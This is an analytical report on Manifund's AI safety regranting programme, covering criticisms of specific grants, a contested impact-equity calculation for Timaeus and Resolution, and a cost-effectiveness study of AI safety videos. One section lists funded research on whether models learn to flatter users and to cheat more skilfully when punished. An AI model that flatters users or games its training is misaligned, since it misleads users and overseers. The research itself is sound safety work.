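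Gleave defended the grant. He said SaferAI was one of very few policy organisations with any traction in the EU, the only one he could think of in France, and unable to take Open Philanthropy's money. The last point is strong, because one of Richardson's own reasons for regranting is to fund what Open Philanthropy will not. Richardson replied only that SaferAI had other funders. The main objection, about management, would apply to money from any funder, so SaferAI is the least convincing of the three poor fits. Gleave had also been modest in his claims for it. He gave it about a quarter of his total budget but said he had not searched widely for alternatives.

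In its one-line closing report on Manifund, SaferAI said it spent the money on general support and hiring two machine learning researchers. It did not say whether the managers coped with the growth. Manifund's 2026 list mentions Gleave's small grants to young researchers, but not SaferAI.

### Chen's four warning signs

Chen saw four common features in the poor fits. The grants were for $100,000 or more, the recipients were established and well funded, only one regrantor was involved, and that person was extraordinarily busy. Here are all six grants against his list, with busyness judged from the regrantors' jobs:

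| Grant | $100,000 or more | Well-funded recipient | Single regrantor | Very busy regrantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Yes | No | No | Yes, the main one |
| ChinaTalk | No | No | No | One of two |
| Shallow review | No | No | No | Yes, both |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Frontiers | Yes | Yes, at least until 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| SaferAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

How busy the regrantors were hardly distinguishes the two groups, since Hubinger, Nanda and Kidd all had demanding jobs. Size doesn't separate the groups either, because Timaeus is an exception. The recipient's existing funding separates them better, although only Epoch is a clear case. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $4.1 million for Epoch's general support in 2025. CAIS had received $5.16 million through Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. But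 Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023), worth about $1.87 million, was meant to last roughly a year, so that money was probably running out when Hendrycks made his regrant.

Only one sign, having a single regrantor, matches all six verdicts, and Chen noted that most regrants have just one. He had also derived the signs from the three poor fits, so they were bound to match those. Apollo Research shows three of the signs, because it had already raised $2 million when it received more than $300,000 from regrantors, two of whom had demanding jobs at Anthropic. Yet in 2026 Manifund counted it among its biggest successes, while admitting that the earlier funding made the grant less exciting.

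All three poor fits were only a few months old when Richardson reviewed them, while Timaeus and ChinaTalk had received their first regrants in 2023. Hendrycks's complaint about timing therefore applies to the other two poor fits as well, at least for their results.

Chen had doubts about all of his signs. It can be right to spend a whole budget on one bet, and an established organisation may make better use of an extra dollar than a new organisation would. People are often busy because they are competent and well connected. Famous regrantors also help Manifund raise money, though he did not want to give this too much weight.

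Chen was particularly wary of waiting for several regrantors to agree. He remembered that everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget should pay for them. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker's answer to this funder chicken was to make occasional small grants to signal interest. Chen preferred regrantors to act like angel investors, who want to get into a good company early. On the warning signs, he concluded that "it's really hard to say".

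### The $400,000 grant for Ethan Perez's research

Later in 2025, *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a LessWrong post covering more than a dozen funders, called Manifund "somewhat mixed". The reviewer had maintained a list of such funders for years and is probably plex, a forum user who describes doing the same work. The reviewer liked Manifund's staff and website but thought it chose regrantors too much for their public profile and too little for their understanding of existential risk. The reviewer especially objected to Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch to start a company that aims to automate work, and to Aschenbrenner, whom the reviewer accused of encouraging an AI race.

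Manifund replied that the critic should judge regrantors by their grants. Besiroglu had not made any yet, and Manifund thought "the one grant Leopold made" was pretty good by many standards. The critic was not impressed by Aschenbrenner's grants, which seemed to be large sums for people who already had money, and asked for a retrospective on the $400,000 he had given two years earlier.

This must be the grant for Ethan Perez's research. Perez's account on Manifund shows two payments of $200,000 in 2023. Manifund was presumably thinking of the same grant and had forgotten the $200,000 that Aschenbrenner gave Epoch.

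On Manifund's *4 different projects*, Perez asked for computing money for eleven full-time researchers, most of them from the MATS training programme. They were studying:

- whether training on human feedback makes models flatter their users;
- whether debates between models help people judge difficult answers;
- how to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it really reaches an answer;
- whether models punished for cheating learn to cheat more skilfully.

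Aschenbrenner thought much of the benefit might come from training junior researchers. By October 2023 Perez had reported two papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One was on flattery and the other on applying human feedback to models that also process images. He expected a paper on written reasoning in about two months, and public results from the debate and cheating projects within about four months. Aschenbrenner then gave the rest of his budget.

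That is the last update on the page, and Manifund has not added the retrospective that the critic wanted. Perez's profile does mention a later best paper award at another major conference, ICML 2024, for showing that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. The paper probably came from the debate project, but without a final report it is hard to say how much of it the grant paid for.

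The critic also complained that applicants may not realise their proposals might go unread by anyone with a budget, and estimated that about two thirds of open proposals had no funding. One suggested remedy was to email regrantors a digest filtered by their interests. Manifund thought its standards were similar to other funders', but agreed that its regrantors were less active than it would like and asked for better candidates. The critic named eight, including Richard Ngo, who was already a regrantor. Manifund's 2026 list includes Ngo and Aschenbrenner, but none of the critic's other seven candidates.

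### The criteria for 2025

Manifund had published its criteria shortly before Richardson's review, when it announced the new regrantors. It wanted people with:

- good taste in projects and people, preferably with a record of being "early and right";
- time to look for grants and help grantees, and ideally a job that brings in leads;
- knowledge of places, subjects or organisations that other funders miss;
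- no easy access to other money for grants.

The last of these excluded most professional grantmakers. Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considered grants below $200,000, so that O'Gara could make smaller and riskier ones. O'Gara made none in that cycle. Manifund has since relaxed the rule, and in its 2026 list it welcomes grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and another funder, Macroscopic.

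Manifund says good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor finds through their own network before Open Philanthropy has heard of it, because donors do not want their money merely to replace Open Philanthropy's. "Small" refers to the recipient, since larger funders should already know of an organisation that has raised more than $1 million. Fast grants pay for urgent needs such as computing or travel, while Open Philanthropy and SFF are better suited to funding annual budgets. Manifund warned regrantors not to apply the "local" test too strictly, since Open Philanthropy sometimes knows about a good project but cannot fund it or is wrong about it. SaferAI was arguably one such project.

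Manifund left regrantors a lot of discretion. It had described typical regrants as $5,000 to $50,000, but its data page for the following cycle lists some that were much larger. Nanda asked Forethought, the largest recipient, to apply, and he and four other regrantors gave it $365,000 in total. Becker alone gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney. That was a large grant from a single regrantor, but Manifund had hoped regrantors would find young organisations like this one, far from the field's usual centres.

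## The 2026 claim that one grant repaid the programme

Timaeus began as a plan for six months of research. Regrantors gave it about $143,000 in 2023, starting in August. When it launched as an organisation that October, it said it hoped to use ideas from mathematics and the sciences to make breakthroughs in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn. Manifund and SFF gave it more in 2024, and Coefficient Giving made two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, in 2025.

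In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit it was founding with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution aims to find principled reasons for confidence that a superintelligent AI would be safe, before anyone builds one. It plans to automate much of the research. A month later Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

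Manifund (2026) then argued that the 2023 regrants to Timaeus, on their own, had more than paid back the whole regranting programme.

### The calculation

Manifund imagined that Timaeus had been a start-up and that its donors had held impact equity, a share in the project's value. It thought about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. It credited Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, however, in case much of the credit belonged to Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. The sum then runs:

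- 20% of $160 million is $32 million;
- $32 million divided by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 is about 53;
- 53 times the regrantors' $143,000 is about $7.6 million;
- the regranting budget to date was $5.2 million.

Manifund stated two assumptions. The first was that all donations in a year count as a single funding round. This probably understates Manifund's return, because its regrantors gave before SFF did, and the earliest investors usually pay the lowest price. The second was that Timaeus sold the same amount of impact equity every year, which lets Manifund use money raised as a substitute for value. If a company sells a tenth of itself each year, a funding round 53 times as large means the company is worth 53 times as much. But selling new shares also shrinks the earlier investors' portion, and Manifund did not account for this dilution.

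Manifund did not make the following calculations. Without dilution, the regrants cover the $5.2 million if Timaeus deserves more than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant. If funders in each of the three later rounds (2024, 2025 and 2026) dilute the regrants' stake by a share *f*, it falls to $7.6 million × (1 − *f*)³.

| Share taken by each year's funders | Stake if Timaeus gets 20% of the credit | Stake if Timaeus gets 50% of the credit |
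|---|---|---|
| 0% (no dilution) | $7.6 million | $19.1 million |
| 10% | $5.6 million | $13.9 million |
| 20% | $3.9 million | $9.8 million |
| 30% | $2.6 million | $6.5 million |

At 20% credit, Manifund's own conservative figure, the stake drops below $5.2 million once *f* passes about 12%. Start-ups often sell more than that in an early round, so Manifund's claim probably fails at that figure. At 50% credit, the claim would hold with dilution of up to about 35% a year. The higher figure has some support, because four of the seven founders whom Resolution named at its launch came from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on Timaeus's approach. But Resolution's research directors report to Irving, and its plans go well beyond Timaeus's work.

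Manifund also counted money that Resolution may never receive. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the base counts, the regrantors' stake is about $5.15 million before any dilution, just short of the programme's budget.

### Whether later funding measures impact

A start-up's shares are valuable because the company may make profits, but Coefficient Giving's $160 million is a cost, paid for research that Resolution has mostly not done yet. If the research fails, Timaeus will have helped attract money that could have gone to something better.

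The grant is still evidence that Timaeus did good work. Coefficient Giving had funded it twice before and employs many specialists, so its opinion carries more weight than Manifund's view of its own grants. But that opinion was not entirely independent of the regrants. Manifund says its regrantors' published reasons for backing Timaeus were useful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders such as SFF, so later funding may partly reflect those early endorsements.

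The size of the grant also reflects how much money was available. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a survey of funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. A similar organisation might have raised far less in 2023, however good its research.

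The biggest difficulty with the claim is the regrants' counterfactual effect. In the 2025 review, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have won its SFF grant anyway, and credited the regrants mainly with an earlier start. An investor earns the same return even if somebody else would have bought the shares the next day, but a donor who wants to make a difference has to subtract whatever would have happened without the donation. Even on Manifund's undiluted figure, the regrants would have to be responsible for about 68% of the $7.6 million to cover the budget, which is hard to reconcile with their having helped Timaeus start only a few months earlier.

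Manifund replied that a few months can be extremely valuable. It cited *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But a head start in 2023 may not last until AI research is automated. Resolution's launch date also depended on its AISI founders and on AI models becoming good enough at mathematics to make automated research worthwhile.

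By the same calculation, SFF's $455,000 is worth about $24 million. The calculation therefore supports funding Timaeus in 2023 much more strongly than it supports choosing regranting over SFF.

Impact equity makes more sense as a way to reward funders. Manifund complained that people who make great early donations don't gain enough influence over later donations, and that fundraising is a slog because funders wait for each other to give first. Rewarding everyone who backed a successful project early would encourage funders to move first, even if another funder would eventually have supported the project. For that purpose, it matters less that the regrants' counterfactual effect was smaller than their share of the equity.

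### The other successes

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund listed five other successes alongside Timaeus:

| Grantee | Amount and date | Regrantors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Joel Becker | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Austin Chen, Marcus Abramovitch | Widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models |
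| WMDP | $190,000, January 2024 | Dan Hendrycks | A standard test for methods that remove hazardous knowledge from models |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Joel Becker, Evan Hubinger | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch | Grew from eight people to about forty |

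Long's grant is the best case for a counterfactual effect. Becker found it "preposterous" that one of the world's leading experts on AI consciousness, with good contacts at the top AI companies, was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to models for his research. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. In his final report, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Eleos later evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Manifund called this the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model.

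Bloom had been working independently for six months when his grant arrived, and it paid for six more. He released SAE Lens, a software library for studying how AI models work internally (interpretability), and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI. Neuronpedia was originally planned as a game but became a platform that DeepMind and Anthropic use for interpretability research. It later received money from several other funders.

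Manifund estimated that Apollo had raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, and that this implied a roughly tenfold return on the regrants, which would make them worth about $3.4 million. Adding this to Timaeus's $3.9 million after 20% dilution would bring the total back above $5.2 million. However, the Apollo figure isn't adjusted for dilution and depends on an estimate of how much Apollo raised.

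Manifund chose the list with help from Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic. It asked the agent to rank Manifund's best regrants in retrospect and thought it had done "a pretty good job". Manifund used the entries ranked first to fifth and eighth, and did not explain why it skipped the sixth and seventh. It also did not report asking the agent for the worst grants. An agent that relies on public information will probably favour grantees who became well known or raised a lot of money.

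Manifund said that because giving is hits-based, a few successes "can prove the value of our program". This is right in principle, because if one grant does more good than the whole programme cost, the programme is worthwhile however many other grants achieve nothing. The six entries cost about $740,000, roughly 14% of the regranting budget, so the programme might have been worthwhile even if the rest of the money did no good.

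The argument only works, though, if the successes are measured in the same units as the costs and the failures do no harm. An investor can't lose more than the money invested, but a bad AI safety project can make things worse, as Richardson feared Epoch's benchmark might. A few successes are also weak evidence about the next round of grants. Manifund picked these six after seeing how about 200 projects had turned out, and the calculation depends almost entirely on one of the six. All of them date from the programme's first fourteen months, so they provide little evidence about the regrantors who joined in 2025.

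### Measuring videos by the minute

In September 2025 Abramovitch, one of Timaeus's first funders, had tried a very different approach. He complained that hardly anyone in AI safety published cost-effectiveness calculations, and wanted to start a "GiveWell for AI safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes such estimates for global health. He and Chen began with videos because the figures were easiest to get. Chen explained in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that he wanted better estimates of the impact of work Manifund funded, and that videos were among its most popular projects.

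Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length of video × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the quality of the audience, where a random person in the world scores 1. *Qf* is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known YouTuber on AI safety. *Qm* is how closely the message matches the evaluator's values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Abramovitch used creators' own viewing figures where he could get them, and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of each video. He divided the result by the cost, counting the value of unpaid time and subtracting revenue from advertising and sponsors.

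Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 ordinary minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8.

Creators quickly found mistakes. Miles calculated that the study had overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, and so underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Michaël Trazzi said it had understated the time people spent watching his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. He also disputed the cost, because Abramovitch had included a cost for weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid. Abramovitch stood by including it, because otherwise creators could look cheap by not paying themselves.

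The weights made even more difference. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, and Trazzi gave it 2.7. Their scores for the TikTok clips were 0.1 and 1. Nanda, Chen and Ryan Kidd had given about $11,000 to the TikTok project, according to Manifund, so this was a rare case of one regrantor scoring work that others had funded. Abramovitch had already criticised the project's spending, but denied adjusting the weights to make it score badly.

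Several readers doubted that minutes watched were the right measure. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, and showed that Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked first by views per dollar. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute.

Trazzi answered that if action was the goal, Abramovitch should count it. In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025), he cited Siliconversations, a channel missing from the study. One of its videos urged viewers to email their political representatives, and produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Trazzi wanted the formula to include actions taken, as well as how neglected and original the content was. Lucia, another commenter, pointed out that viewing time covers only the first step between funding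 and reduced risk. Martin Percy similarly said that YouTube's metrics show exposure, not effectiveness. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, described surveys testing whether its media work changed people's minds. On average, 22% of those exposed came to see AI as an existential risk, and the change lasted.

The study therefore measured impact no more directly than Manifund's calculation for Timaeus. But it applied the same measure to all the channels, including those that did badly, and published enough of its working for the people it assessed to correct it. Manifund has not published scores for its unsuccessful regrants. Chen thought that he and Abramovitch should perhaps have asked grantmakers what they would pay for one quality-adjusted minute. That would have put a price on the videos, as impact equity does for Timaeus, but the price would also have depended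 on grantmakers' opinions.

### Part-time and full-time grantmakers

Manifund has often heard the objection that donors should prefer organisations staffed by specialised, full-time grantmakers. *A Donor's Biggest Decision* makes this case at length, although it uses "regrantor" to mean a professional fund. In it, regrantorfan, an anonymous donor who has given millions of dollars, compares amateurs who choose their own grants to hobbyists explaining heart surgery to a surgeon. Regrantorfan argues that bad donors rarely find out they are bad, because nothing forces them to notice, and that when money is spread among many amateurs, weak projects that better-informed funders have rejected are more likely to get funded.

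This applies only partly to Manifund's regrantors, who are amateurs at grantmaking but often experts in the work they fund. regrantorfan concedes that some of their own best donations were personal picks, made after years of getting to know a field, and that professional funds for AI safety are few and hard to assess. Manifund fares worse against regrantorfan's advice that donors ask a fund which grants did not work out and what it learned, because its 2026 appeal contains only successes.

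The main one of Manifund's three answers was that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, since any one grantmaker has a limited network and knows only some subjects. This is plausible and fits Becker's experience that his best idea came first, but it supports keeping budgets small and using regrantors alongside professionals.

Manifund also argued that regranting is easier to expand, because giving someone a budget takes much less effort than hiring and managing them. Estimates in the funder bulletin support this for small grants. The bulletin lists 234 grants by Manifund in 2025, including those outside regranting, with one full-time employee working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving published 226 AI safety grants and had 70 staff. But Coefficient Giving gave more than sixty times as much money, and the figures leave out the regrantors'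 unpaid hours.

The remaining answer was that regranting trains people. Manifund's example was Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023, joined METR in 2025 and co-wrote some of its most discussed research. Manifund did not show that regranting had helped him reach that position.

### Repaying early funders

Readers of the Timaeus post suggested a simpler reward than impact equity. One proposed that a small funder should get its money back whenever a larger funder later supports the same project. If a small fund gave $50,000 and Coefficient Giving then gave $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would repay the small fund. At present, a funder who expects Coefficient Giving to support a project has a reason to hold back, and the reader recalled an SFF grantmaker admitting to this. Repayment would encourage funders in that position to give quickly.

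SFF already has something similar, called speculation grants. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that announced its first round in 2026, seems to be planning its own version. Another commenter preferred a system that nobody would have to join, in which large funders would repay anyone who had backed an excellent project early.

Under the $50,000 proposal, Manifund would have got back $143,000 for Timaeus, not $7.6 million. That could have funded another young organisation, but would not have covered many failures. A fund that is repaid only the original amount shrinks whenever a project finds no larger backer. It also has a reason to prefer projects that Coefficient Giving is likely to support, even though regrantors are supposed to find the ones Coefficient Giving will miss. The reader thought the scheme would make sense if small funders were faster and did more good per dollar.

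Donors can already get money back from companies they fund through Manifund. They can invest or lend, and Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the donor's Manifund account. Manifund gives the example of JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI safety fund AISTOF and has arranged two investments and a loan worth $1.15 million in total.

### The plans for 2026

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund said that with $2 million, it would initially give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each, and later give more to those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

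Manifund later published a list of 34 people it would like to appoint, and changed its smaller plan. If it raised $2 million, it now hoped to give everyone on the list $50,000. This would cost $1.7 million and spread the money among at least twice as many people as the earlier version. The change fits Becker's finding that a regrantor's best ideas run out quickly. Many of the 34 had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether others were interested.

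The criteria had become looser too. A good regrantor needed at least one of taste, dealflow and "hustle", Manifund's word for finding and following up grants. Manifund wanted people who had made good decisions before to get more money, and its candidates included four of its successful grantees: Long, Bloom, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus. But it also said it was happy with all its past regrantors, with one exception that reads like a joke. If Manifund would take back almost everyone, a regrantor's record can affect the size of their budget but rarely loses them the role.

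The other new feature is the self-funded regrantor, who gives away at least $50,000 of their own money through Manifund and chooses the grants. Manifund would also like employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets, because many of its best regrantors have worked at such companies and may now be rich. It tried the idea with a programme in which Leo Gao made very small grants from money earned at OpenAI. Donors who spend their own money have a stronger reason to avoid bad grants than regrantors who spend someone else's.

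This would tie Manifund's income more closely to the fortunes of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely those companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude had estimated 10%, and that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that the main backers of SFF and Coefficient Giving were also heavily invested in AI, in which case a crash would also hurt Manifund's alternatives.

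Manifund has not announced how much it raised for 2026. The total granted through regrantors rose from $5.1 million in mid-2026 to $5.64 million by late November. That increase is more than the $100,000 or so left over from the previous cycle, so some new money had probably arrived, but it could have come from self-funded regrantors as well as from donors to a shared pool.
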